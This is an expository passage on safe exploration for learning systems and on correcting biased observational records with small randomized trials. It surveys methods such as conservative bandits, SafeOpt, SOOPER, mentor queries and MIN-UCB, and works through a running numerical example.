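A safer limit compares the trials with a default that people already trust, such as the operators' current practice. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this approach for a learner that repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the result of the one it picked. The learner's total expected reward must never fall below a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the default would have earned by then.

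Suppose the default earns $\mu_0$ per round on average, and $m$ of the first $t$ rounds are probes. If the tester assumes that every probe earns nothing, the other rounds have to meet the requirement alone:

$$(t-m)\,\mu_0 \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

The $\mu_0$ cancels, leaving $t \ge m/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the tester can run one probe in every 20 rounds, so the 13 trials that usually expose the error in A take 260 rounds. Comparing A with B takes 560 trials, or 11,200 rounds.

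A less strict version assumes that each probe earns at least $\ell$ on average. The requirement becomes

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\alpha}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{\mu_0}\right)$$

The operators succeed in 74% of cases, so the wait for 13 trials of A depends on $\ell$ as follows:

| Success rate assumed for A | Where it comes from | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The worst imaginable case | 260 |
| 31.5% | The lowest rate that fits the records | 150 |
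| 60% | The true rate, which the tester doesn't know | 50 |
| 90% | The model's prediction | No waiting |

Using the model's prediction makes the reasoning circular again, because an action that the model predicts will do better than the default appears to need no limit. The worst-case figure of 31.5% also comes from the old records, but it allows for any amount of hidden confounding, provided new cases resemble the old ones.

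The expected harm is much smaller than the rule allows for. If 13 randomly chosen cases get A, about 5.2 will fail, compared with 3.9 if they get B and 3.4 if the operators handle them. The trials cause about 1.3 extra failures compared with B, or 1.8 compared with the operators. The full comparison of A and B causes about 50 more failures than leaving all 560 cases to the operators. Using A for the next 4,000 cases without testing it would cause 560 more failures than leaving those cases to the operators.

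These averages hide a difference between hard and easy cases. A hard case is 35 percentage points less likely to succeed with A than with B, while an easy case is 15 points more likely to. In 13 trials, A leads to about 2.3 more failures than B among the hard cases and about 1.0 fewer among the easy ones. A limit on total reward does not specifically protect the hard cases.

Wu and colleagues also give a method that decides in each round whether it is safe to try an action other than the default. It picks the action that could plausibly be best, then cautiously estimates what the total reward would be if it tried that action next. If the estimate meets the requirement, it tries the action. Otherwise, it uses the default. An untried action is assumed to earn zero reward until real results support a higher figure. Including the old records in this calculation would remove that caution, because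 A would start with a narrow interval around 90%.

Wu and colleagues prove that the safety requirement adds a loss proportional to $1/\alpha$, so halving the permitted shortfall roughly doubles the extra loss. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. A simpler approach, which uses only the default until it has built up enough reserve to experiment, has a considerably worse guarantee.

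*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows the default to be a policy whose action varies from case to case, as the operators' does, rather than a single action. However, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions affect later situations, returning to the default may not restore the reserve straight away. For example, a driver who takes over from a learned policy in the middle of a skid may be unable to prevent a crash.

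### Handing control back to a cautious policy

In such tasks, the system has to hand over while the default can still recover. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with a cautious policy learned offline or in a simulator. Their method, SOOPER, sets a budget $d$ for the total cost of an episode, such as the number of collisions. Leaving out the discount that the method applies to later costs, it lets the exploring policy act only while

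$$c_{\text{so far}} + \hat c_{\text{rest}} + \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{rest}} < d$$

Here $c_{\text{so far}}$ is the cost already incurred, and $\hat c_{\text{rest}}$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy to the end. The last term adds a margin for the model's uncertainty over those steps. If the budget is 25, the cost so far is 12, the predicted remainder is 9 and the margin is 5, the total is 26, which exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy takes over.

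Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy had learned under slightly wrong physics. In all five, the largest cost recorded during training stayed within the budget. In another simulated task, the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded steps, and SOOPER improved on it while staying within the budget. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around three tyres, starting from a policy learned in a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car's final reward was about twice that of the starting policy, and the car stayed within its cost limit throughout.

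These are good results, but the race-car figures are average costs across the five repetitions, so they don't show how often a single drive went over the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) points out that a limit on expected total cost doesn't address violations in individual states. It tries to identify states from which every policy will eventually break the safety constraint, but misleading records in the offline data could distort its estimates. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also relies on a learned estimate, handing control to a recovery policy when the predicted cost of failure passes a threshold.

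SOOPER provably stays within its budget with high probability if the starting policy is safe and the true environment lies within the model's uncertainty range. In practice, Wendl and colleagues measure that uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's predictions, which doesn't reflect errors that its members share. In the running example, the ensemble predicts a failure rate of 10% for A, with a spread of 0.8 percentage points. Adding ten times the spread gives only 18%, while the true failure rate is 40%.

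The losses so far are measured rather than predicted, though, so tracking them provides some protection even when the predictions are wrong. Unexpected failures use up the budget and trigger the switch. This works well for many small losses, but the switch comes too late if the first failure is a disaster.

### Expanding a safe set step by step

When an action is a setting on a scale, such as a dose or the speed of a machine, a tester can start with settings known to be safe and move outwards in small steps. SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known method of this kind. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and how it fails.

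SafeOpt assumes that performance can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of distance between two settings. If $\ell(x)$ is a lower confidence bound on performance at a safe setting $x$, and $h$ is the lowest acceptable performance, a new setting $x'$ is safe when

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between them. Suppose a machine must score at least 60, its score can change by at most 5 points per unit, and tests at setting 10 give a lower bound of 75. Every setting up to 13 is then safe. If tests at 13 give a lower bound of 70, the tester can move on to 15. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the safe range, SafeOpt picks the one with the widest uncertainty.

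If the score can really fall by 8 points per unit, the machine could score as low as 51 at setting 13, and the tester would find out only by running it there. The method can also miss a better setting beyond an unsafe stretch, because it never crosses one. It can't help with a choice like the one between A and B, which has no intermediate settings.

SafeOpt's second, less visible assumption is that the tester knows a limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a technical measure of its complexity. The confidence bounds that SafeOpt computes with a Gaussian process are valid only if this limit is known. Fiedler and colleagues found that the implementations they knew of used rules of thumb instead, such as an interval of two standard deviations on each side. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated function, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting, even though they had given it a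 correct value of $L$ and the right kind of smoothness.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of methods that depend on this limit in practice, because engineers cannot derive it from what they usually know. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the limit from data. Too low an estimate can lead to unsafe trials, and too high an estimate can stop exploration early.

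Fiedler and colleagues instead propose a method whose safety doesn't depend on the RKHS norm. It still needs a value for $L$, but an engineer may be able to choose one from knowing how quickly the machine's behaviour can change. They advise against estimating $L$ from trials, since those trials would already have to be safe.

### Asking before unfamiliar actions

A limit on total reward lets later gains offset a loss, which makes no sense when the loss is a death or a destroyed machine. If a system has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its average record looks excellent, but its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore judge a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

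A learner that can only experiment has no safe way to find out whether an untried action is excellent or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues give it a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that, when asked, shows what it would do. They first prove that asking isn't always enough. If situations fall into many separate groups, each with its own safe action, advice about one group doesn't help in the others. A learner that asks in only a shrinking share of steps must then guess too often, and in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

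They get a positive result by assuming *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They also assume the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner then follows its own policy in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

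Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to tasks in which the learner must also earn reward and nobody can reset the environment. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constant factors, a learner whose inputs are each described by one number would ask roughly 32,000 times in a million steps. With ten numbers per input, it would ask roughly 530,000 times, or on more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large, and suggest that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions.

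But the saving would depend on the records containing the features that matter for safety. The learner queries an operator only when a situation looks unfamiliar, and the guarantee assumes that it measures similarity perfectly and observes everything relevant. In the running example, an easy case and a hard one look identical in the records, so the distance between them is zero. If an operator recommends A for an easy case, the learner will reuse that advice for a hard one without querying again, even though A succeeds in only 25% of hard cases.

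Operators can see the difficulty themselves, so they could be allowed to step in without being asked. But if they refuse most trials of A in hard cases, its success rate will again be close to 90%, which hides the error that the trials are meant to find. To avoid this, the operators should judge each case before an action is randomly assigned, and record every refusal. The trials then give a fair result for the approved cases, and the refusals show which cases the result doesn't cover.

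### Making a trial less harmful

When no mentor is available, or the mentor doesn't know what an action will do, the tester can try a weaker version of the action. This limits the harm a single trial can do, but the effect is also smaller and takes more trials to detect. If the effect is proportional to the action's strength and the noise stays the same, an action a tenth as strong takes 100 times as many trials.

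Whether total harm falls depends on how harm grows with the dose. Suppose the expected harm per trial is proportional to the dose $q$ raised to some power $k$. The number of trials is proportional to $1/q^2$, so

$$\text{total expected harm} \;\propto\; q^{\,k-2}$$

If harm is proportional to the dose ($k=1$), using a tenth of the dose increases total harm tenfold. If harm grows with the square of the dose, total harm stays the same, and it falls only if harm grows faster than that. Small doses are therefore most useful when large ones can do disproportionate damage. Moving from small doses to large ones also requires a smoothness assumption, as in SafeOpt, because if harm begins at a threshold, a harmless small dose is little evidence that a full dose is safe.

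The tester can sometimes make the action reversible instead. A program that may need to delete files can move them to an archive for a month, and a company testing a pricing system can promise refunds to customers the system overcharges. This tests the prediction only up to the point of reversal. An archive shows whether anyone misses the files within a month, but not whether someone will need them a year later.

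It may also be unclear which actions are reversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns this from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, the method classifies the change as irreversible. With old records this can be wrong, because people may never have tried to reverse the change.

A stopping rule limits the harm from a whole series of trials. If the tester stops testing A at the fourth failure, which already decides the result, the trials can't produce more than four failures. If A's true success rate is 60%, the trials end after 9.4 cases on average instead of 13, which reduces the expected number of failures beyond those the operators would have had from 1.8 to 1.3. The tester should fix the rule before starting, since it's easy to dismiss a fourth failure as bad luck after it happens.

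When the possible harm is severe, even one failure may be too many. In the earlier example, a model predicts one serious accident in 10,000 cases when the true rate is one in 1,000. If the tester plans 3,000 trials and stops at the first accident, there is a 95% chance of an accident. If the model were right, the chance would still be 26%. If even one accident would be unacceptable, the tester should not run the trials and has to rely on other evidence, such as engineering analysis or near misses in normal operation.

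### Running the model silently beside the existing system

A model can also make predictions and recommendations without acting on them. The operators still make every decision, and the tester compares the predictions with what happens. This adds no risk to any case if the operators don't see the recommendations. It can reveal faulty data feeds, a changed mix of cases, or predictions that were poor from the start.

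Running the model silently doesn't reveal the error in its prediction for A. In another 4,000 cases, the operators would use A in about 1,400 and succeed in about 1,260 of them, which matches the predicted 90%. The model would have recommended A in the other 2,600 cases too, but the operators would use B in those, so nobody would learn how A would have done. Running the model silently for longer wouldn't help, because the new results would be observational data like the old ones.

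The silent period is more useful if the operators also record information that they can see but that the old records left out. Suppose they note the difficulty of each case before they know the outcome. About 100 of the 4,000 cases will be hard ones that got A, and about 25 of those will succeed. Averaging A's success rates for easy and hard cases with equal weight then gives an overall success rate of 60%, give or take about 4 points.

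This exposes the error without any experimental actions, but only because difficulty is the one hidden factor in the example. In a real service, the operators might also respond to something they don't think to write down. Thirteen trials of A in randomly assigned cases would test the prediction even if no one had identified the hidden factor.

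## Combining a few trustworthy trials with many biased records

After a short trial of A, the tester has two sets of cases with different success rates: 1,400 old cases, of which 90% succeeded, and 13 randomly assigned cases, of which, say, 8 succeeded. Pooling them gives 1,268 successes in 1,413 cases, or 89.7%. The trials barely change the estimate because pooling gives an old case the same weight as a randomly assigned one. Even after 280 trials with 168 successes (60%), the pooled rate would be 85%.

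Discarding the records would also be wasteful if their bias were small. Suppose an analyst gives the recorded average a weight of $w$ and the average of $n$ trials a weight of $1-w$. If the records are unlimited but off by $b$, the expected squared error is

$$w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With the best choice of $w$, this error is the same as that of $n + \sigma^2/b^2$ trials without any records. The records are therefore worth at most $\sigma^2/b^2$ extra trials, however many of them there are. For A, with a true success rate of 60% and $\sigma^2$ of 0.24, that comes to:

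| Bias in the recorded rate | Most trials the records can replace |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,400 |
| 3 points | about 270 |
| 10 points | 24 |
| 30 points | 2.7 |

The actual bias for A is 30 points, so its 1,400 records are worth fewer than three trials. But to choose the best weight, the analyst has to know roughly how large the bias is, and the records don't show that.

### Learning the bias from a small experiment

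Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, use a small experiment to learn the bias and then correct the records for it. Let $\tau(x)$ be the true effect of a treatment on people with recorded characteristics $x$, and let $\omega(x)$ be the effect that the records suggest. The correction is the difference between them, $\eta(x) = \tau(x) - \omega(x)$. The method has four steps:

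1. Fit $\omega$ to the large set of records with any standard method.
2. Turn each outcome in the experiment into a rough estimate of the treatment effect. If a coin flip decided who got the treatment, double the outcome of each treated person, and double the outcome of each untreated person and make it negative. Each of these numbers is far from the effect, but they are right on average.
3. Subtract the effect that the records predict for each person, and fit a simple function, such as a straight line in $x$, to the remainder. This function is the estimate of $\eta$.
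4. Add the estimated correction to the effect from the records.

In the running example, the records contain only the action and the outcome, so the correction is a single number. A leads B by 24.6 points in the records. If A trails B by 10 points in a trial, the correction is −34.6 points and the corrected estimate is 24.6 − 34.6 = −10 points. This is the same as the trial result, so the records have added no information.

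The records become useful when they show how the effect differs between kinds of cases. Suppose the service has two branches. In the records, A leads by 30 points at the north branch and by 20 at the south branch. In a trial at the north branch, A trails by 5 points, so the correction there is −35 points. If the bias is the same at the south branch, A trails by 15 points there, and the manager has learned this without running a trial there.

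The weak point is the assumption that the bias is the same. Kallus and colleagues allow it to vary with recorded characteristics, but only in a simple form that the experiment can determine, such as a straight line. They argue that this is safer than extending the experiment's result to new people, because the bias may follow a simpler pattern than the effect does. Their assumption is also weaker than the usual one of no hidden confounding, which amounts to assuming that the correction is zero everywhere.

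In one of their simulations, the true effect was a curve, $0.75x^2 + 2x + 1$, while the bias was a straight line. The records covered values of $x$ from about −3 to 3, but the experiment covered only −1 to 1. The best straight line through the effect in that narrow range would predict an effect of 7.25 at $x = 3$, where the true effect is 13.75. The method took the curve from the records and used the experiment only to estimate the bias, so it recovered the effect reasonably well even outside the experiment's range.

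Kallus and colleagues also tested the method on data from a real experiment that began in Tennessee in 1985, in which schools assigned pupils at random to small classes of 13 to 17 or regular classes of 22 to 25. They used test scores from 4,218 pupils at the end of first grade. Their small experiment was a random sample of between 10% and 50% of the 2,811 pupils in rural or inner-city schools. They made confounded records from the remaining data by keeping all the pupils in regular classes but only the lower-scoring half of those in small classes. These records also included urban and suburban pupils, who were not in the small experiment, and the researchers left the type of area out of the data they gave to every method.

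The corrected estimates were consistently closer to the experimental truth than estimates from either source alone, and they improved as the experiment grew. But the test probably suited the method, because the researchers removed the top half of small-class pupils in both kinds of area, so the bias was likely similar in each. In real records, doctors at one hospital may respond to a hidden factor that doctors at another ignore, and a correction learned at the first hospital could then make estimates for the second worse.

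The method also assumes that taking part in the experiment doesn't change how people respond to the treatment. For example, operators who know a case belongs to a trial might handle it more carefully, and the correction would then include the effect of that extra care.

### Correcting a model's average with a few real cases

Sometimes the tester only wants an average, such as the success rate of one action, and has a model that predicts the outcome of each case. In 2023, the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* for this purpose. The simplest version averages the model's predictions over many cases and adds the average error measured on a few real ones:

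$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction, $Y$ is the real outcome, $N$ is the number of cases with only a prediction, and $n$ is the number of real trials. If the trials are a random sample of the same population, any bias in the predictions appears in both terms and cancels. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

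Predictions take little compute, so $N$ can be large, which makes the first term small. The tester then needs fewer trials if the model's errors vary less from case to case than the outcomes do.

A model trained on the service's records predicts 90% for every case that gets A. Its errors vary as much as the outcomes, so it saves no trials. If operators recorded the difficulty of each incoming case, a better model could predict 95% for easy cases and 25% for hard ones. The variance of the errors would fall from 0.24 to about 0.12, and 137 trials of A would give as precise an estimate as 280. The saving would be the same if every prediction were 5 points too high, because the second term removes a constant error.

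Poor predictions can make this version worse than the trials alone, since a model that predicts at random adds its own noise to $Y - f$. A later refinement multiplies the predictions by a weight, which the tester estimates from the data. With the best weight and many predictions, the fraction of trials still needed is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes:

| Correlation between predictions and outcomes | Trials saved |
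|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

For a robot, the predictions can come from a simulator. The tester runs the policy in simulation from thousands of starting positions and repeats a random selection of those runs on the real machine. The number of real trials this saves depends on whether the policy fails from the same starting positions in simulation as on the robot. A simulator can save many trials even if it always overstates the success rate by 20 points, but it saves none if it gets the overall rate right and predicts failures from the wrong positions.

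Like the method of Kallus and colleagues, this one takes the overall level entirely from the trials and uses the records or the model only for the differences between cases. Both methods are therefore safe against a constant bias. But when the records show no differences between cases, neither method reduces the number of trials needed to find A's average success rate. To reduce it, a learner has to rely on the recorded average itself.

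### Why trusting the records is always a risk

An ideal learner would use the records when they are accurate and ignore them when they are not. The service with actions C and D shows why this is difficult. In the records, C succeeds in 60% of cases and D in 50%. Suppose the service will handle 10,000 more cases. If the records are accurate, each trial of D loses 0.1 successes on average, so the 37 trials that would usually expose an error in D's rate lose 3.7 successes. A learner that relies on the records and skips these trials avoids that loss, but it loses 1,000 successes if D really succeeds in 70% of cases.

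Running fewer trials doesn't avoid the problem. A learner could try D five times and drop it unless at least four succeed. If D's true success rate is 70%, this learner drops the better action 47% of the time, compared with about 20% after 37 trials.

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove a general version of this. They compare learners by their *regret*, the reward lost compared with taking the best action every time. Their benchmark is UCB, a standard method that ignores the old records. UCB estimates each action's reward optimistically, as its average so far plus a margin that shrinks as the action gets more trials, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Over $T$ rounds, an action worse than the best one by $\Delta$ adds regret of order $\log T/\Delta$.

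The proof uses two worlds with two actions each. The offline data come from the same distributions in both worlds, and they show action 2 trailing action 1 by $T^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1/2. In one world this is true. In the other, action 2 is better than the records suggest by an amount $s$, which is large enough to make it the best action:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C\log T}\;T^{\beta-\epsilon/2}}$$

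Suppose a learner improves on UCB in the world where the records are right, with regret of at most $C\,T^{\beta-\epsilon}\log T$. Each use of action 2 there adds $T^{-\beta}$ to its regret, so it can use that action at most $C\,T^{2\beta-\epsilon}\log T$ times on average. Detecting a difference of $s$ takes around $1/s^2$ trials, which is also $C\,T^{2\beta-\epsilon}\log T$. The learner therefore tries action 2 too few times to tell the worlds apart reliably. In the world where the records mislead, it often keeps using action 1, and its regret is at least of order $T^{1-\beta}$. When $\beta = 1/4$, that is $T^{3/4}$, while UCB's regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$ even in its worst case.

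The trade-off remains however many records there are, because even exact offline averages don't show whether they apply to new cases. The proof covers learners whose advantage over UCB grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't rule out a fixed saving such as 10%. It also concerns only guarantees that hold in every possible situation. A manager with good reason to think the records are right may sensibly accept the risk, but that reason has to come from outside the records.

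Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove a matching result for a tester who wants to find the best action in as few trials as possible, with a fixed chance of error. The tester must keep to that chance of error even when the records mislead, so the penalty for relying on them is extra trials. Any method that saves many trials when the records are right will, in some other case where they mislead, need more trials than a method that ignores them. The excess grows as the permitted chance of error shrinks.

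Yang and colleagues' proof is somewhat narrower than Cheung and Lyu's. Its records differ between the two worlds, and action 2 looks even worse in the world where it is actually better. Their proposition also caps the number of records for action 2, though they later describe the conclusion as holding for unlimited records.

### Putting a limit on the bias

Both papers get around the problem by giving the learner one more piece of information, a *bias bound* $V$ for each action. This is a number that the recorded average is assumed to be within, in either direction, of the true average:

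$$V(a) \ge |\mu_{\text{off}}(a) - \mu_{\text{on}}(a)|$$

Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, starts by trying each action once. In every later round it does the following:

1. For each action, compute the usual UCB estimate from the $N$ real trials alone, $\bar R + \sqrt{2L/N}$, where $\bar R$ is their average reward and $L$ grows slowly with the number of rounds.
2. Compute another optimistic estimate from the trials and the $M$ old records together, where $\bar X$ is the recorded average:

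$$\frac{N\bar R + M\bar X}{N+M} + \sqrt{\frac{2L}{N+M}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,V$$

3. Keep the smaller of the two estimates.
4. Take the action whose remaining estimate is highest, and add the result to its trials.

The last term in the pooled estimate accounts for the largest bias $V$ allows, scaled by the share of the data from the records. If $V$ is valid, both estimates are above the true average with high probability, so the smaller one is too.

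Suppose the best action succeeds in 70% of cases, and another action, E, succeeds in 50%. E has 1,000 old records, also with a 50% success rate, and 11 successes in 20 real trials. For simplicity, this example uses a margin of two standard errors. The trials alone give an upper limit of about 77%, so E could still be the best action. With a $V$ of 5 points, the pooled limit is 50.1 + 3.1 + 4.9, or about 58%, and the learner can drop E. With a $V$ of 40 points, the pooled limit would be about 92%, so the learner would use the 77% limit from the trials.

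Cheung and Lyu show how much the records are worth for an action that trails the best one by $\Delta$. Let

$$\omega = V + (\mu_{\text{off}} - \mu_{\text{on}})$$

If $\omega$ is at least as large as $\Delta$, their guarantee shows no benefit from the records, but MIN-UCB still does about as well as UCB. If $\omega$ is smaller, each record reduces the number of trials needed to drop the action by $(1-\omega/\Delta)^2$. They also prove that no reliable method can save many more trials than this.

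| Action | Error in its recorded rate | $V$ | Gap to the best action | Trials replaced by each record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | none | 5 points | 20 points | 0.56 |
| C | none | 5 points | 10 points | 0.25 |
| C, if the records understated it | 5 points too low | 5 points | 10 points | 1 |
| A | 30 points too high | 30 points | 10 points | 0 |
| A | 30 points too high | 58.5 points | 10 points | 0 |

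Surprisingly, records that are biased against a poor action can be more useful than accurate ones, because they help the learner drop it sooner.

The last row uses the only $V$ for A that the records can justify, which is the distance from the recorded 90% down to the worst-case 31.5%. This $V$ is much too loose to help. Knowledge from outside the records could tighten it, but to no less than 30 points, because the records overstate A by that much. That is three times A's gap to B, so the records still couldn't help show that A is worse. The manager needs about as many trials of A as without the records.

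A valid $V$ can make the records useless, but a $V$ that is too small can make the learner abandon the better action. Suppose the manager of the service with C and D sets $V$ at 5 points for both actions, and D has 1,000 records. D's recorded rate is 50%, so its pooled limit starts at about 58%, below the 60% that C achieves. D actually succeeds in 70% of cases, but the learner will stop trying it, possibly for a very long time, and so repeat the self-confirming error that the trials were supposed to fix.

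In Cheung and Lyu's simulations, each of four actions had 10,000 records and the learner acted for 10,000 rounds. MIN-UCB did well when $V$ was small and matched ordinary UCB when $V$ was large. Methods that always included the records were much less stable. Extra records helped when $V$ was 0.1 but made little difference when it was 0.3.

Yang and colleagues' method, LUCB-H, uses $V$ in a similar way to identify the best action. It computes an upper and a lower limit for each action, with and without the records, and keeps the tighter version of each limit. It then tries the leading action and its closest rival until the leader's lower limit reaches the rival's upper limit. Its guarantee has a stricter condition, since it shows that the records save trials only if $\omega$ is below a quarter of the gap. For a 10-point gap like the one between A and B, $V$ would have to be below 2.5 points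 even if the inferior action's recorded rate were exactly right.

Yang and colleagues tested LUCB-H on five simulated actions with true averages of 0.8 for the best and 0.4 for the rest. When the averages in the records were 0.4 for the best action and 0.6 for the others, LUCB-H needed about as many trials as the standard method without records. When the best action's lead was larger in the records than in reality, LUCB-H needed significantly fewer. In the main simulations, they supplied valid values of $V$, which a real tester would have to find.

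### Where a bias bound can come from

Cheung and Lyu point out that, by their impossibility result, a learner cannot beat UCB by estimating $V$ from the trials as they come in, because measuring the bias would take the same trials the learner hoped to save. After 280 trials of A, for example, the tester knows that A's recorded rate is about 30 points too high, but by then also knows A's true rate to within about 6 points.

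Cheung and Lyu cite earlier work that sets such bounds by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and checking it on the rest. This can't reveal hidden confounding if all the data are old records, because the held-out part has the same bias. An assumed limit on the strength of confounding does give a $V$, but that $V$ may be too small if the limit is too low. For A, a limit of 2 on $\Gamma$ gives a $V$ of 6.5 points, although the true bias is 30.

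Earlier trials of other actions are a better source for estimating the error in the records. A company that has run trials of ten other actions can compare each result with that action's recorded rate to see how large the errors usually are. This relies on the new action being like the earlier ones, much as the correction in *Wrong Together* relied on the simulators making similar errors in different countries. Ten comparisons also provide little evidence about rare, very large errors.

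Biased records are most useful when they contain whatever influenced the choice of action. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that can place an advertisement below a video or an image. Users who like videos click on 11% of ads below videos and 14% of those below images, and the rates for other users are 1% and 4%. Both groups therefore click more often on ads below images. But in a log of 400 users, those who like videos mostly saw ads below videos, so the average click rate is 8% for ads below videos and 6% for ads below images.

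The log includes each user's taste, so the company can correct for it. Ye and colleagues' method draws an imaginary user, lets the learner choose a placement, and looks for a logged user with the same taste who saw that placement. If it finds one, the learner treats the logged result as its own. The learner goes through as many of these virtual rounds as the log allows before acting on real users. They compare four strategies over 10,000 new users, half of whom like videos:

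| Strategy | Expected clicks lost compared with always using images |
|---|---|
| Choose the placement with the higher average in the log | 225.6 |
| Correct the log for users' tastes, then choose once | 52.3 |
| Test both placements on the first 4,000 users | 60.1 |
| Start from the corrected log and keep learning | 5.6 |

If the log had left out users' tastes, the same method would have started from the misleading averages. Ye and colleagues examined this kind of error in another simulation, with two actions whose true rewards are 0 and 0.5. They added a bias to the worse action's records and ran the learner for 500 rounds. Using the records gave the lowest regret when the bias was 0 or 0.3, but ignoring them was best when it was 0.9. At that level, more records increased the regret of the methods that used them.

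The turning point matches their theory, in which the records help as long as they still rank the two actions correctly. This holds when the difference between the actions' biases is smaller than the true gap between the actions. The running example doesn't meet this condition, since the biases differ by about 35 points and the true gap is 10. A tester can't check the condition without already knowing the true ranking.

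When the records lack the confounder, knowledge of how the variables affect each other can still narrow the range of possible success rates. The method in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data* (Huang and Wu, 2024) requires someone to supply a causal graph. It handles both hidden confounding and *selection bias*, which arises when some kinds of cases are more likely to be recorded than others. The method looks for limits on each action's true success rate in two ways and keeps the tighter result.

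One way to bound the success rate is to split its calculation into factors, estimate the factors that the graph allows, and let each of the others take any value from 0 to 1. The other is to find an additional variable that would make the calculation possible if somebody could set it too. For example, suppose the graph implies that the records are reliable about A once the communication channel is fixed, and the records give a success rate of 65% by phone and 45% by e-mail. A's overall rate must then be between 45% and 65%, whatever the mix of channels.

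An analyst could convert this range into a $V$ by measuring how far its ends are from the recorded rate. Huang and Wu use the range more directly, by capping each action's optimistic estimate at its causal upper limit. They prove that this reduces regret whenever some action's limit is below the true reward of the best action. A limit of 65% for A would be enough, because B succeeds in 70% of cases. The worst-case limits in the running example, 96.5% for A and 77.5% for B, are both above 70%, so they don't meet this condition.

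They tested the method on about 15,000 simulated records with both kinds of bias. The limits contained the true reward for all 16 kinds of case they checked, and a learner that used the limits had the lowest regret over 15,000 rounds. Learners that started from uncorrected or partly corrected averages did worse than one that ignored the records. However, the simulation used the correct causal graph. A graph that leaves out an influence on the operators' choices could produce a narrow range that excludes the true reward, and the records might not reveal the error.

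### Combining biased records with an imperfect simulator

Engineers often have a simulator as well as records, and both may be wrong. Linial and colleagues' 2024 benchmarks, B4MRL, pair datasets with flawed simulators so that researchers can test methods that use both. The problems they cover include errors in the simulator's equations, missing parts of the state, mismatches in how the two sources describe states and actions, and hidden confounding in the data.

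As with two models that disagree, comparing the sources isn't enough to show which is right. They can correct each other only if each provides reliable information that the other lacks.

Suppose engineers build a simulator of the service that gives the right success rates for easy and hard cases but doesn't include how common each kind is. The records contain the overall success rates of A and B but not the difficulty of each case. If A succeeds in 95% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, a recorded rate of 90% means that about 93% of the cases that got A were easy. The same calculation shows that 27% of the cases that got B were easy. The operators used A for 35% of cases and B for 65%, so half of all cases must be easy. The analyst can then work out the true rates of 60% for A and 70% for B without running any trials.

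An error in the simulator can undo this. If it puts A's success rate in hard cases at 50% instead of 25%, the same calculation gives 72% for A and 70% for B, and the manager will choose the wrong action. The result would look plausible and be consistent with both sources. It would usually take about 94 randomly assigned cases to show that 72% is too high, compared with 13 to refute the original 90%, because the combined estimate is closer to the truth.

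Liao and colleagues' method for transportable offline learning, which carries over to a new setting, relies on extra information in the records instead of a simulator. One useful kind is a *proxy*, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden factor. Suppose staff tick a "complex case" box on a form for 80% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones. Treating the box as the true difficulty removes only a small part of the bias and gives A an estimated success rate of 86%.

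An analyst who knows the two error rates can do better. Among the 1,400 cases that got A, staff ticked the box in 340. If $e$ of these cases were easy and $h$ were hard, then

$$e + h = 1400, \qquad 0.2\,e + 0.8\,h = 340$$

which gives 1,300 easy cases and 100 hard ones. Solving the same equations for the successes gives 1,235 and 25, and so the correct success rates of 95% and 25%. The box also shows when the mix of cases changes. If staff start ticking it for 32% of new cases instead of 50%, the share of easy cases has risen to 80%, and A has become the better choice for a policy that treats all cases alike.

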